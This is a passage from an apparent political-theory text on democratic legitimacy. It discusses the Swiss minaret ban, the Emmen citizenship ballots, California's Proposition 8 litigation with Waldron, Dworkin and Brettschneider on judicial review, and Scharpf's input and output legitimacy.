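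Supporters also appealed to popular sovereignty. Baycan and Gianni describe a widespread Swiss view that citizens are free and able to judge for themselves, so their decisions are legitimate whatever the outcome. This national tradition is a form of pure proceduralism, with an exception for mandatory international law.

The strongest objection to the ban is that it discriminates. A town may limit the height of towers for everybody, but the constitution now forbids one religion's towers and leaves those of other religions to local planners. This objection doesn't depend on how important minarets are to Islam. A state that barred one religious group from owning red bicycles would wrong its members even if their religion didn't require them to own one. The Federal Commission against Racism, an official advisory body, argued in its release *FCR criticizes the "Minaret Initiative"* (2008) that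 the proposal also defamed Muslims.

Baycan and Gianni compare several critics who agree that the ban is unjust but disagree about why. David Miller thinks a historic majority may shape public space to suit its own culture, and that the ban violates no human right because minarets are not essential to Muslim worship. But he thinks this justifies at most restrictions on particular minarets, which local people should decide on. He also objects that a constitutional amendment takes the issue out of ordinary politics. This objection is weaker in Switzerland than elsewhere, since citizens there often amend the constitution. Cécile Laborde objects that the campaign forced an identity on Muslims. Few of them had asked for minarets, but the majority treated the minaret as a symbol of what Muslims wanted and then rejected it.

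### Did the procedure fail?

Baycan and Gianni go further and argue that the vote was defective as a procedure. They take their standard from Swiss practice, on which a popular decision is legitimate because autonomous citizens make it, and because the groups it affects have had a part in working out a compromise. The country's language groups rely on long consultations of this kind. Baycan and Gianni think that Muslims lacked two kinds of recognition:

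- *As autonomous people.* Years of campaigning had portrayed "the Muslim" as someone whose religion does his thinking for him and who therefore cannot be a democrat. Before a vote in 2004 on easier naturalisation, the People's Party warned of a Muslim majority by 2040.
- *As political agents.* If a Muslim asked for some accommodation, opponents treated the request itself as an attack on democracy, so Muslims could not bargain as other groups do. Federal authorities did not systematically consult Muslim associations about countering these portrayals, and were reluctant to enforce the law against hate speech.

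One poster in the campaign for the minaret ban showed a woman in a full veil beside minarets that looked like missiles on a Swiss flag. Some cities, including Basel and Lausanne, refused to display it, while Zurich and Geneva allowed it. Gerber, in a chronicle of Swiss politics, records that press coverage focused on whether such posters were permissible and that, with few exceptions, the ban's opponents were hardly visible.

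This may be a fault in the procedure, or it may be an objection to the result put in procedural terms. One test is to imagine that the same posters had gone up and the same consultations had not taken place, but 57.5% had voted no. Baycan and Gianni's argument implies that this decision would also have lacked legitimacy, and they accept that the missing preconditions undermine outcomes "whatever these outcomes may be". Youssef Ibram, an imam in Geneva, took a similar view before the vote, when he said that Muslims would lose from the campaign however it ended. So the complaint is at least partly procedural. Still, hardly anyone would have complained to the court in Strasbourg about a no vote, which suggests that the content of the ban gives the complaint much of its force.

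Baycan and Gianni concede that a better-regulated debate would not necessarily have changed the outcome. If officials had consulted Muslim associations for two years and the posters had been fair, a purely procedural objection would no longer apply, and the ban would be legitimate, though still unjust. But their account of equal recognition also includes legal protection against majority decisions that disregard a minority's autonomy or its equal part in politics. A fair debate cannot supply that protection if the majority still votes for such a decision, so this part of their argument limits what a vote may decide.

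Their two complaints therefore need separate answers. A state that consults every affected group except one has broken a procedural rule, and observers can check whether it did. But voters break no procedural rule by holding a false and insulting view of Muslims, so anyone who discounts their votes for that reason is judging what they voted for. Regulating posters more strictly would not avoid this difficulty, because free debate is also a procedural requirement, and the government would have to decide which portrayals of a minority were too insulting to print.

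Voters' motives were mixed. Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums, reports that more than 80% of left-wing voters rejected the minaret ban and almost as large a share of right-wing voters supported it, so the centre decided the result. Among voters who favoured an open and modern Switzerland, 40% voted for the ban, and Swissvotes concludes that hostility to foreigners alone cannot explain the outcome.

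The clearest procedural fault may be that most of the people whom the ban concerned had no vote, including many who had lived in the country for years, though the ban's critics mention this less often. Baycan and Gianni report that only 11.7% of Muslims in Switzerland were Swiss citizens in 2000, and that later estimates put the share at about 31%. The votes of those excluded would probably not have changed the result, since the ban won by 400,570 votes and the voters' booklet put the entire Muslim population, including children, at between 350,000 and 400,000. But people can object to having had no say even when their votes would not have changed the result.

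### Losing again and again

Defenders of popular votes often reply that everyone loses sometimes, but Muslims in Switzerland may doubt that their losses are so ordinary. Voters rejected proposals for easier naturalisation in 2004. In 2021, 51.2% of voters approved a national ban on covering the face in public. In June 2026 Geneva, which had rejected the minaret ban more firmly than any other canton, voted by 51.37% to bar elected members from wearing conspicuous religious signs in plenary sessions. La Télé's *Genève : signes religieux interdits pour les élus en séance plénière* (2026) notes that the rule covers crosses and kippas as well as headscarves, but that feminist and anti-racist groups saw it as harassment of Muslim women. The pattern is older than Muslim immigration. The first popular initiative that Swiss voters accepted, in 1893, banned slaughtering animals without stunning them,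 and so outlawed kosher butchery.

A record like this raises the problem of persistent minorities. *How to Justify Democracy to the "Constant Losers"* (Su 2019) describes a country where most people care about economic growth and a few are environmentalists. Every year the two goals conflict somewhere, the country votes, and growth wins.

A pure proceduralist finds nothing wrong with this. Each ballot has the same weight, and before anyone knows how the others will vote, each voter has the same chance of deciding the result. For example, if three people vote yes or no, each one decides the result when the other two disagree. That happens in two of the four possible combinations of the other two votes, so each voter's chance is one half.

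But if the first two voters always agree, the third never decides anything, although the rules have not changed. Critics say that asking her to accept this procedure is like asking her to settle a dispute by tossing a biased coin. These critics, whom Su calls moderate proceduralists, still support equal votes but add that each group should get its way some of the time. Partly for this reason, Ben Saunders has defended a lottery among ballots, much like Estlund's Queen for a Day.

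Su objects that the moderate view gives no way to determine how often a group must win, such as whether it is fair if the environmentalists win one vote in twenty. Somebody would also have to judge how important each vote is, since winning on the design of a stamp does not make up for losing on worship. A theorist who makes these judgments is assessing results and no longer relying on the procedure alone.

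Su looks instead to the discussion before the vote. A group that always loses can still count as equal if its members may speak freely, if others listen to them, and if their arguments can change votes. But the group can check only the first of these conditions. Nobody has to tell the environmentalists whether anyone considered their arguments, and they may reasonably suspect that nobody did. Su therefore proposes that the state institute public justification, a regular exchange of reasons between the majority and the minority.

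It is difficult to give reasons for a decision made by secret ballot. The 2009 booklet printed the organisers' reasons for the minaret ban, but the 1,535,010 people who voted for it may have had quite different ones, and an electorate cannot explain its decision afterwards. Swiss judges had already ruled in 2003 on what this means for votes about named individuals.

### Emmen, 2000: neighbours vote on citizenship

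A foreigner who wants to become Swiss needs the consent of a municipality, the canton and the federal state. In most municipalities an elected council or a town meeting decided, but some held secret ballots. Emmen, a town near Lucerne, adopted ballots in 1999. Officials examined the applicants and sent each household a leaflet with details such as their origin, work and length of residence.

On 12 March 2000, Emmen's voters decided on 23 citizenship applications covering 56 people. They approved four, covering eight people, all Italian. They rejected the other 19, whose applicants mostly came from the former Yugoslavia. The town's officials had found that the applicants met the legal requirements.

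Some of the rejected applicants appealed, and on 9 July 2003 the Federal Supreme Court annulled the refusals. It reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Voters who decide on an application are exercising the state's power over a particular person. The constitution requires anyone who does so to respect basic rights, so it binds voters as it binds officials.
2. The constitution forbids discrimination on grounds of origin. Voters had accepted the Italians and refused the applicants from the former Yugoslavia, and nothing else in their files explained the difference. This was enough to raise a presumption of discrimination, which the town had to rebut.
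3. The constitution also gives people a right to a hearing in proceedings that concern them, and this includes a right to learn the reasons for an adverse decision. Without reasons, an applicant cannot tell whether she has grounds for appeal.
4. A secret ballot cannot produce reasons, because nobody knows why each voter voted as he did. So the town could not rebut the presumption, and the refusals also violated the duty to give reasons.

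The court sent the applications back to the town to be decided again by a procedure that could meet these requirements, and did not grant citizenship itself. In a second ruling on the same day, it upheld the city of Zurich's decision to block a local People's Party initiative that would have introduced ballots on citizenship applications there. Later rulings allowed town meetings to keep deciding applications, since people at a meeting can state their reasons before they vote.

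The duty to give reasons looks purely procedural, because it governs how a town decides and leaves the decision to the town, but in practice it depends on the ban on discrimination, which is a rule about which reasons are acceptable. Suppose Emmen's voters had met in a hall and openly resolved to refuse a man because he was born in Kosovo. They would have fulfilled the duty by giving that reason, and only the ban would help him. The ban is in turn hard to enforce unless towns state their reasons.

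The court's argument does not extend easily to the minaret vote. Voters in Emmen were applying legal criteria to named people, as a judge or an official does, whereas voters in 2009 were making a general rule, and legislators do not usually owe each affected person an explanation. Muslims in Switzerland could fairly reply that this difference matters little to them, since everyone knew which group the rule targeted.

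The People's Party held that granting citizenship is a political act, which the people may perform or refuse as they like. Its initiative "For democratic naturalisations" would have let each municipality's voters choose the body that decides on applications, and made that body's decisions final. In June 2008 voters rejected the initiative by 1,415,249 to 804,730, with only one canton in favour (Swiss Federal Council 2008). Parliament had already adopted an alternative in December 2007, an amendment that requires reasons for a refusal, which took effect in January 2009.

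Nearly 64% of voters chose to keep the limits that judges had placed on municipal majorities in 2003, which makes it hard to describe those rulings as judges against the people. Many of the same people voted for the minaret ban only 17 months later. A proceduralist can regard the duty to give reasons as legitimate because the people endorsed it. But by that reasoning, the duty would have become illegitimate if 305,260 voters had switched sides, even though the rejected applicants' complaint would have been just as strong.

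### What happened when councils took over

The Emmen vote covered only 23 applications in one town on one day, and they could have differed in ways that the files did not show. In *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (2013), the political scientists Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner studied 2,429 applications that voters in 44 municipalities had decided by secret ballot between 1970 and 2003. Because the researchers also had the leaflets, they knew nearly everything that the typical voter knew about each applicant, and could compare applicants who differed on paper only in their origin.

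In the votes on citizenship applications, an applicant's country of origin mattered more than any other characteristic, including language skills, integration and economic standing. The share of no votes was about 40% higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar applicants from northern and western Europe. A difference of that size can decide an application, for example by raising the no vote from 36% to about 50%.

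Hainmueller and Hangartner found signs of two motives. Voters seemed to use origin to guess at things the leaflet left out, such as whether an applicant would find work, and they also seemed to dislike certain groups. Good economic credentials helped applicants from the disfavoured countries more than others, which fits guessing. The gap between origins was much wider in municipalities where voters were more hostile to foreigners, which fits dislike.

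Their second study, *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019), used the 2003 rulings as a natural experiment, since many municipalities had to move the decision from voters to elected councils even though local opinion had not softened. Using data on about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009, it compared changes in naturalisation rates between municipalities that switched and those that did not over the same years. The rate rose by about 60% after the switch. It rose most for the groups that had done worst under popular votes, and in areas where voters were more hostile to foreigners.

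This is strong evidence that the choice of procedure affected who became Swiss. The councils answered to the same local voters who had been turning applicants down, so a change in the electorate cannot explain the rise. Hainmueller and Hangartner attribute it to the fact that voters can reject a qualified applicant in secret and without consequences, while councillors must give written reasons that a court may review. The effect was larger where the prospect of judicial review was more prominent, which fits this explanation.

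The councils that took over the decisions also had to give reasons and could face appeals, so the finding does not show that elected politicians are generally kinder to minorities than voters are. A council that could refuse people without giving reasons might have behaved much like the voters. A higher rate also does not prove by itself that more decisions were correct. Some of the rise may come from people who had not dared to apply while their neighbours would be voting on them, though that would also count against the ballots.

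A third study, with Giuseppe Pietrantuono, suggests that refusing someone citizenship has lasting effects. It compared applicants who had narrowly won their ballots with applicants who had narrowly lost, two groups separated by little but luck. More than a decade later, those who had won took more part in politics and knew more about it. So a majority that refuses citizenship to a group also weakens that group's voice in later decisions, including votes like the one on minarets.

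None of these studies can settle whether the ballots were legitimate. An instrumentalist will say that councils had the better claim to decide because they treated applicants more justly. But a higher naturalisation rate is not enough to support that claim, since an official who approved every application would have raised the rate further without being entitled to decide. A defender of the ballots could accept all the findings and still argue that a community may choose its members, even if it chooses badly. Answering that argument requires showing that applicants who have met the published conditions are owed equal treatment, which no comparison of naturalisation rates can establish. The studies do rule out the defence that voters were only judging each applicant on merit.

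The advantage of elected bodies also does not carry over to general laws. The federal parliament opposed the minaret ban by large majorities. But Swissinfo's *Swiss canton votes to ban headscarves for girls under 16* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the elected parliament of the canton of Aargau backed a motion to ban headscarves for schoolgirls up to the age of 16, over the opposition of the canton's government. Because the motion proposed a general rule, members of the cantonal parliament did not have to give any particular girl a reason.

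## California's Proposition 8: whether courts may overturn a majority

Opponents of Switzerland's minaret ban could find no court that would rule on it, but both state and federal courts ruled on California's Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that stopped same-sex couples from marrying. State judges upheld the vote, and federal judges later overturned it. The judges disagreed partly because some asked whether the voters had followed the right procedure, while others asked whether voters could take this right away at all.

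### Three popular votes and six court rulings

In 2000, 61% of California's voters approved a statute that recognised only marriages between a man and a woman. In 2005 and 2007 the legislature passed bills to allow same-sex marriage, but Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed both. In May 2008 the California Supreme Court ruled, by four votes to three, that the restriction violated the state constitution. About 18,000 same-sex couples married over the next few months.

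Opponents of same-sex marriage had meanwhile collected signatures for Proposition 8, which would put the restriction into the constitution. Its official title plainly stated what the measure would do. The record of the vote, *Eliminates Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry* (2008), gives 7,001,084 in favour and 6,401,482 against, so it passed with 52.2% of the vote. It would have failed if about 300,000 of its supporters had voted against it.

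The challengers returned to the state court. They argued that the measure undid the constitution's core commitment to equality and stopped courts from protecting minorities, according to *Strauss v. Horton*, a summary by Lambda Legal, one of the groups that sued. Their legal argument depended on the distinction between amending the constitution and revising it. Voters can amend it by initiative with a simple majority, but a constitutional convention or two thirds of each house of the legislature must propose a revision before the people vote on it. The constitution doesn't define either term. According to the legal website FindLaw, earlier rulings had treated a measure as a revision if it fundamentally changed the existing plan of government.

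In *Strauss v. Horton* (2009), the California Supreme Court considered whether Proposition 8 was an amendment or a revision, whether it violated the separation of powers, and what it meant for existing marriages, but not whether it was just. California Courts' *Supreme Court Rejects Challenges to Prop. 8* (2009) reports that the court upheld the measure six to one and that existing marriages remained valid. The majority held that Proposition 8 was an amendment because a revision concerns the structure of government, which the measure did not change. They also stressed that same-sex couples could still have nearly all the legal rights of marriage as domestic partners.

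Chief Justice Ronald George wrote both the 2008 ruling that recognised same-sex couples' right to marry and the 2009 ruling that let voters remove it. The two were consistent, because the first interpreted the constitution and the second addressed who may change it. In the 2009 case, *Strauss v. Horton*, Justice Werdegar agreed that the measure was a valid amendment but rejected the majority's definition of a revision. She thought that definition let them avoid a hard question about an initiative motivated at least partly by group bias. Winek (2010), in *Digest*, records one partial dissent, by Justice Carlos Moreno, who argued that taking equal treatment away from a minority changes the constitution's foundations, so a simple majority could not do it. His rule is about procedure, but judges could apply it only by looking at what a measure does.

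Two couples then sued in federal court under the US Constitution. After twelve days of testimony, Judge Vaughn Walker ruled in August 2010 that Proposition 8 served no legitimate purpose and was unconstitutional, and that the size of the majority behind it was irrelevant. California's governor and attorney general declined to defend the measure, so its sponsors appealed. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013) the US Supreme Court held that the sponsors had no standing to appeal, because they had no more at stake than any other citizen. This left Walker's ruling in force, and same-sex couples began marrying again within days. In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) the Court extended the right to same-sex marriage to every state.

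The ban remained in the text of California's constitution until 2024, when voters replaced it by approving Proposition 3. The legislature had proposed the measure, and some legislators feared that the Supreme Court, which had overruled its own decision on abortion rights in 2022, might do the same with marriage. Proposition 3 recognised a "fundamental right to marry, regardless of sex or race", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *California voters approve Proposition 3, reaffirming gay marriage in the California Constitution* (2024). It passed by 9,477,435 votes to 5,658,187, or 62.6% in favour, according to California Secretary of State's *Official Declaration of the Vote Results on State Ballot Measures* (2024). In November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal seeking to overrule *Obergefell*. If it ever does overrule the decision, the state constitution will still protect same-sex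 couples' right to marry in California.

| Date | Who decided | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2008 | California Supreme Court | Content: does the restriction violate the state constitution? | Yes, 4–3 |
| November 2008 | Voters | Should the constitution contain the restriction? | Yes, 52.2% |
| May 2009 | California Supreme Court | Procedure: could voters add it by initiative? | Yes, 6–1 |
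| August 2010 | Federal trial judge | Content: does it violate the US Constitution? | Yes |
| February 2012 | Federal appeals court | Content: may voters withdraw a right from one group without a legitimate reason? | No, 2–1 |
| June 2013 | US Supreme Court | Procedure: may the sponsors appeal? | No, 5–4 |
| June 2015 | US Supreme Court | Content: must every state let same-sex couples marry? | Yes, 5–4 |
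| November 2024 | Voters | Should the constitution protect the right? | Yes, 62.6% |

The 2013 ruling in *Hollingsworth* was purely procedural, but it decided what happened to Proposition 8. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the *Obergefell* opinion two years later, dissented. He argued that initiatives exist so that citizens can make law without their officials, and that officials should not be able to defeat an initiative by refusing to defend it.

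### Waldron's case against judicial review

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) argues that judges should not have the final say on disputed rights. He opens with the 2003 ruling that brought same-sex marriage to Massachusetts, which he admits heartened people who had felt like second-class citizens.

He objects to strong judicial review, which lets courts refuse to apply a law passed by an elected legislature. He does not object to weak review of the British kind, in which judges may declare that a statute violates human rights, but the statute stays in force unless ministers or Parliament change it.

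Waldron limits the argument to societies that meet four assumptions:

1. Their democratic institutions work reasonably well, including a legislature elected by universal suffrage.
2. Their courts also work reasonably well, and judges do not represent voters.
3. Most people and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
4. People nevertheless disagree, persistently and in good faith, about what those rights are.

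He then distinguishes outcome-related reasons for giving a decision to a particular person or body, which concern who is likely to decide well, from process-related reasons, which concern who is entitled to decide. For example, a mother on a bus has the right to decide whether to discipline her child, even if another passenger would decide more wisely.

Waldron thinks the outcome-related reasons are inconclusive. Defenders of courts say judges see how a law affects real people, are guided by a written list of rights, and must give reasons. He answers that advocacy groups choose litigants to suit their case, and that the focus has mostly moved away from the individuals by the time a supreme court hears it. He says a written list draws judges into arguments about wording and precedent. Legislators also give reasons, which he thinks are often better. He contrasts the 1966 House of Commons debate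 on abortion, whose roughly hundred pages went straight to the moral questions, with the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Roe v. Wade*, which gave those questions a few paragraphs.

The litigation over Proposition 8 partly supports him. An advocacy group recruited the couples who sued, and two of the six rulings in the table were decided on technical questions about revisions and standing. But in Walker's courtroom, witnesses testified for days about what marriage is for and how children of same-sex couples fare, and lawyers could cross-examine them. The campaign before the vote had nothing comparable. Some of its best-known advertisements warned about what schools might teach.

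Waldron thinks the process-related reasons favour legislatures almost completely. A citizen who loses can ask why these people decided the matter, and why her side's votes didn't count for more. Legislators can answer that she had an equal vote in choosing them, and that majority voting among them gives every citizen's opinion roughly equal weight. Judges can answer the first question by saying that elected politicians appointed them, which Waldron calls "staggeringly inadequate" by comparison. Their answer to the second is worse. They also decide by majority vote, but they represent nobody, so citizens' claim to equal treatment doesn't explain why five judges should defeat four. One judge's change of mind would have reversed each of the rulings of 2008, 2012, 2013 and 2015.

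Waldron concludes that a legislature should have the last word, since procedural reasons clearly favour it and outcomes favour neither side. *In Defense of Judicial Review* objects that he must also show that the gains from better decisions by courts don't outweigh the procedural drawbacks. That is hard to settle if, as Waldron holds, nobody can show that courts make better decisions. Hutchinson (2009) thinks Waldron concedes too much by treating outcomes as a separate consideration at all. He argues that without an agreed way to identify the right answer about rights, claims about good outcomes rest on claims about good processes.

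### Whether a popular vote meets his assumptions

Proposition 8 fits Waldron's argument badly because no legislature passed it. His first assumption describes a large assembly with committees, hearings, usually two chambers and several rounds of debate, in which members can amend a bill. An initiative's sponsors write its text, and voters can only accept or reject it. California's legislature, the kind of body he defends, had voted twice for same-sex marriage. The state court agreed with the legislature in 2008 when it struck down the statute that voters had passed by initiative in 2000.

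Waldron's process-related reasons nevertheless apply even more strongly to a popular vote. He defends voting in legislatures as an approximation of majority voting among all citizens, and an initiative lets citizens vote directly. Californians seem to share this view. The research institute PPIC found after the 2008 election that 67% of voters were satisfied with the initiative process, and that they trusted one another more than their elected officials to make policy. But Waldron's claim that majorities decide about rights as well as courts do relies mainly on the quality of debate in legislatures, so it gives much less support to initiatives.

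The third assumption, a general commitment to minority rights, is in dispute. Waldron thinks people misuse "tyranny of the majority" by applying it to any vote they lose. He distinguishes the decisional minority, the people who lose a vote, from the topical minority, the people whose rights it concerns. He worries about cases where the two groups coincide, such as white legislators outvoting black ones to preserve white privilege. They don't coincide on abortion, since men and women are on both sides.

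Gay men and lesbians were only a few per cent of California's voters, so most of the 6.4 million people who voted against Proposition 8 were heterosexual. This suggests a real disagreement about rights, in which many people voted for a right they would never use. In the imagined temple vote, too, most of the losing side belonged to the majority group. However, almost nobody who voted for Proposition 8 gave anything up, and most of the people it affected voted against it. California's vote therefore falls between Waldron's two examples.

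Waldron allows that his argument against judicial review fails where a minority faces entrenched prejudice and is too isolated to form alliances. He also warns against calling a view prejudiced merely because it rests on religious conviction, and many supporters of Proposition 8 could defend themselves on that ground. Werdegar still saw group bias. Someone has to decide whether the exception applies, and if judges do, they are ruling on their own power.

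Even where prejudice is common, Waldron thinks courts help only if judges are less prejudiced than other people and safer from retaliation. Federal judges were safe because they serve for life, but state judges are often at risk. In 2010 Iowa voters removed three justices whose court had allowed same-sex marriage the year before.

### Dworkin's reply

In *Freedom's Law* (1996), Ronald Dworkin argues that democracy is government by people who treat one another as equal members of a community. Majority rule has authority only among such people, so he does not see courts and democracy as opponents in a dispute like this one. Brettschneider, in *Balancing Procedures and Outcomes Within Democratic Theory*, quotes his three conditions for membership: a part in collective decisions, a stake in them, and independence from them. Waldron illustrates Dworkin's view with terrorists who hold a majority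 vote on a captive's fate and let the captive vote too. The vote would give them no authority over the captive.

Dworkin says that a court does not harm democracy when it correctly strikes down a law that denies some citizens equal membership, because the community becomes more democratic. If the court is mistaken, its decision harms democracy, but no more than the same mistake by a legislature would. He therefore wants to give such questions to whichever institution is most likely to answer them correctly, which need not be a court.

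Dworkin's argument covers only the conditions of democracy. He concedes that citizens would lose some self-government if unelected experts could replace a legislature's income tax, even with a fairer one. To use his argument against Proposition 8, someone must show that marriage, like free speech, is one of those conditions. Dworkin thought it was, and in *Is Democracy Possible Here?* (2006) he argued that marriage has a meaning, built up over centuries, that no substitute can match. He also argued that a state may not reserve marriage for some couples because most people think those couples' way of life is better, so the domestic partnerships that the state court stressed would not satisfy him.

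Waldron replies that Dworkin's premise can be read in two ways. It could mean that majority rule is legitimate only among people who hold the correct view of one another's rights, a standard no society has ever met. Or it could mean that majority rule is legitimate only among people who take one another's rights seriously and try in good faith to work out what they are. People can do this and still disagree, so a majority that makes an honest mistake keeps its authority. On the second reading, Dworkin's case against Proposition 8 depends on its supporters' motives.

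Waldron argues, as he does about the Queen's voting system, that citizens lose some self-government when judges settle such a question for them, even if the judges are right. When the majority is wrong, he thinks citizens can at least take comfort that the mistake was their own.

This last point is weak for couples who could not marry, since the mistake was mostly other people's. But Dworkin's claim that nothing is lost also has an odd result. By 2024 every same-sex couple in California could marry, so on his account Proposition 3 only made that right more secure. Many of the 9.5 million people who voted for it surely thought that their public agreement mattered too.

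### Margaret's dilemma

Corey Brettschneider's theory explains what the 2024 vote added. He imagines Margaret, a democratic theorist on the supreme court of a country with national plebiscites, who must decide whether to strike one down and wants only to make the most democratic decision. Two other justices know their answers before they have read the measure. Justice Process tells her that the people have spoken and any intervention would be a loss to democracy. Justice Results, who shares Dworkin's view, tells her to strike the plebiscite down if it conflicts with the values behind self-government.

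Brettschneider argues that procedures and outcomes both matter because both can express the same core values: equality, autonomy and reciprocity, which means treating one another as equal and self-governing. People exercise autonomy both when they vote on their laws and when they choose whom to marry. A plebiscite that restricts basic freedoms therefore brings these values into conflict, and democracy loses something whether a court upholds or overturns the result, so the court can only try to reduce the loss.

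Brettschneider sorts decisions into four boxes, which California's history nearly fills.

| | The outcome respects the core values | The outcome violates them |
|---|---|---|
| **The majority's decision stands** | Proposition 3 (2024) | Proposition 8, until 2013 |
| **A court overrides it** | Walker's ruling against Proposition 8 (2010) | None; striking down Proposition 3 would have been an example |

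A pure proceduralist sees no democratic difference between the two votes in the top row, and Justice Results sees none between the two decisions in the left column. Brettschneider ranks Proposition 3 above the other two because citizens themselves endorsed the equality that gives their votes authority. In his view, overriding a majority can be right but still fall short of the democratic ideal.

### How to strike the balance

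Brettschneider thinks a fixed rule that always favored outcomes, or always favored procedures, would give absurd results, though it would be simpler. If outcomes always prevailed, a court would have to strike down a town's limit on the brightness of holiday lights, because the limit slightly restricts people's freedom. If procedures always prevailed, Virginia could have kept its ban on interracial marriage, which the US Supreme Court struck down in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967).

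He borrows a method from American courts. Judges presume that an ordinary law is valid if it has a rational purpose, but that a law violating a basic right is invalid unless its defenders show a compelling reason for it. He thinks *Loving* was right because Virginia's law interfered with perhaps the most important choice in a person's life and gave racial bigotry the force of law. He condemns *Lochner v. New York* (1905), which struck down a popular limit on bakers' working hours, because in his view the limit increased workers' autonomy and threatened no democratic value.

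Proposition 8 is a harder case than *Loving*. A Virginia court had sentenced Richard and Mildred Loving to a year in prison, suspended on condition that they leave the state. Proposition 8 punished nobody, and couples kept nearly all the legal benefits of marriage. Seven million people also voted for it directly, whereas legislators had passed Virginia's law. Brettschneider suggests that judges should need stronger grounds to strike down a constitutional amendment, because amendments need more than a simple majority. That reason doesn't apply in California, where 52.2% of the vote was enough to pass Proposition 8.

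On the other side, Brettschneider gives restrictions on whom people may marry as an example of an attack on the core values. Domestic partnership gave couples similar rights under a different name, but by withholding the name "marriage," the state told them that it ranked their relationships lower. On his premises, Margaret would probably strike down Proposition 8, though with more regret than in *Loving*.

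Brettschneider's method settles less than it seems to, because the presumption turns against a law only once a judge decides that it violates a basic right. Californians disagreed about whether Proposition 8 did. Most of its supporters accepted a right to marry but denied that it covered same-sex couples. A judge who shared their view would uphold the measure under Brettschneider's method.

Roussin (2019), in *Deux conditions de la légitimité démocratique*, also requires both a democratic procedure and acceptable content, but gives the procedure some priority when the two conflict. She allows that one may occasionally be missing without making the whole regime illegitimate. A Californian could therefore have condemned Proposition 8 without doubting the state's right to govern.

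In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, the political scientists Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) prefer a fixed boundary around what majorities may decide. Majorities must not override individual liberties or the democratic process, and courts may block even a referendum that does. But majorities must be able to decide elections and ordinary legislation, so a court that strikes down ordinary laws too freely also undermines democracy. Levitsky and Ziblatt count choosing the gender of one's spouse among the protected liberties because most Western democracies now agree on it. This reasoning fits 2024 better than 2008, when most of California's voters disagreed. Either the judges of May 2008 acted too early, or the boundary needs a justification other than agreement.

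### Who decides, and what may be decided

Waldron and Dworkin mainly ask different questions, Waldron about who should decide and Dworkin about what may be decided, and an answer to one does not settle the other. Someone could believe that Proposition 8 exceeded what a majority has the standing to do, but also that no judge had the standing to overturn it, and so consider both the law and the court's ruling illegitimate. Someone else could believe that voters may decide anything, provided that judges check the signatures and the count.

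In *Obergefell*, the majority and the dissent each focused on one of the two questions. Kennedy's majority opinion addressed what a state may deny to a couple. Chief Justice John Roberts argued in dissent that the case was about whether elected representatives or five lawyers should decide, whatever one thought of same-sex marriage. Each side could accept much of what the other said and still reach its own conclusion.

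The people who enforce limits on majorities can misjudge where those limits lie. In 1972 the US Supreme Court dismissed a Minnesota couple's claim to a marriage licence in a single sentence. In 1986 it upheld, by five votes to four, a Georgia law that made gay sex a crime, and it reversed itself only in 2003. California's legislature had repealed the state's ban in 1975. Gay Californians were therefore right to trust their legislature over the Supreme Court in 1986, and they were also right to trust federal judges over the voters in 2010. This supports Waldron's view that outcomes don't consistently favour either courts or legislatures, though one may still do better on a particular question at a particular time.

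Under weak review, Walker could have declared in 2010 that Proposition 8 violated the couples' rights and left the voters to decide what to do about it. This would have respected the voters' claim to decide and still made them face the judge's reasons. But the couples would have had to wait until a majority changed its mind. California didn't vote on the matter again until 2024. Without the court rulings it might have voted sooner, but nobody can say when or how the vote would have gone.

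## The euro crisis: input and output legitimacy, and what citizens accept

The voters and judges who disagreed over Proposition 8 belonged to one country, and the losing side could campaign to change the law. In the euro crisis, which began in 2010, ministers who answered to voters in some countries set conditions for lending to others. Those conditions covered the pensions and wages of people who could not vote those ministers out. On 5 July 2015 Greek voters rejected one list of conditions, and eight days later their government accepted another that many Greeks thought harsher.

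Scholars of the European Union usually discuss such cases using Fritz Scharpf's distinction between input legitimacy (government by the people) and output legitimacy (government for the people). He developed it to explain why people should obey decisions they dislike.

### Why obey an unwelcome decision?

Every government taxes people and limits what they may do, often against their wishes. It can force or pay them to comply, but a state that had to watch or reward everybody would be oppressive and wasteful. Most people obey out of habit. Scharpf (2012), in *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity and Its Collapse*, argues that habit may not be enough when a rule burdens people heavily and they could break it at little risk. Compliance then depends largely on whether they believe the government is entitled to decide.

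Scharpf (2009), in *Legitimacy in the multilevel European polity*, asks what good reasons citizens have for their beliefs, rather than what those beliefs are. His theory is therefore about legitimacy in the normative sense, although it starts from a practical need.

People need stronger reasons to accept a greater sacrifice. Someone who always wears a bicycle helmet needs no argument for a helmet law. People also need less persuading if they can opt out, as patients can when a national health service has long waiting lists but lets them seek treatment abroad. Scharpf therefore compares the strength of a justification with the size of the demand. A justification that is enough for a rule on labelling jam may be far too weak for a cut in pensions.

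### The input answer

One reason to obey laws is that they are the people's own. This reason works well when people agree. When they disagree, they can require unanimity or let the majority decide. Unanimity is easier to justify, since nobody can complain about a decision they consented to, but it lets a single holdout block any solution.

Majority rule needs more justification than people tend to assume. Suppose a valley has 60 farmers upstream and 40 downstream. A dam would be worth €100 a year to each upstream farmer and would cost each downstream farmer €300, so the upstream farmers would gain €6,000 in total and the downstream farmers would lose €12,000. If everyone votes for their own advantage, the dam wins by 60 to 40. If the upstream farmers give their neighbours' losses more than half the weight they give their own gains, they vote against it.

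Scharpf thinks "the will of the people" can justify majority decisions only if voters reason in the second way. This excludes majorities that hate the minority and majorities that merely pursue their own interests within the rules. So the temple vote also fails on the input side if its supporters gave no weight to what the worshippers would lose.

People are more likely to take one another's losses into account if they think of themselves as one group. Scharpf calls this sense of being one group a "we-identity" and treats it as a precondition of majority rule. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who imagines Germany absorbing Denmark and telling the Danes not to worry because they will have full representation in the German parliament. The Danes would be horrified, not only because they would always be a minority but also because they don't belong to the people whose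 majority would rule them.

Scharpf admits that nobody can say exactly what makes up such an identity. Religious and language divisions seem to undermine majority rule in Belgium and Canada but much less in Switzerland. A shared identity also carries a danger, because it makes a majority more generous only to the people it includes. The Sinhalese leaders of Ceylon, for example, had a strong sense of who "we" were and used it to decide who could vote.

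### The output answer

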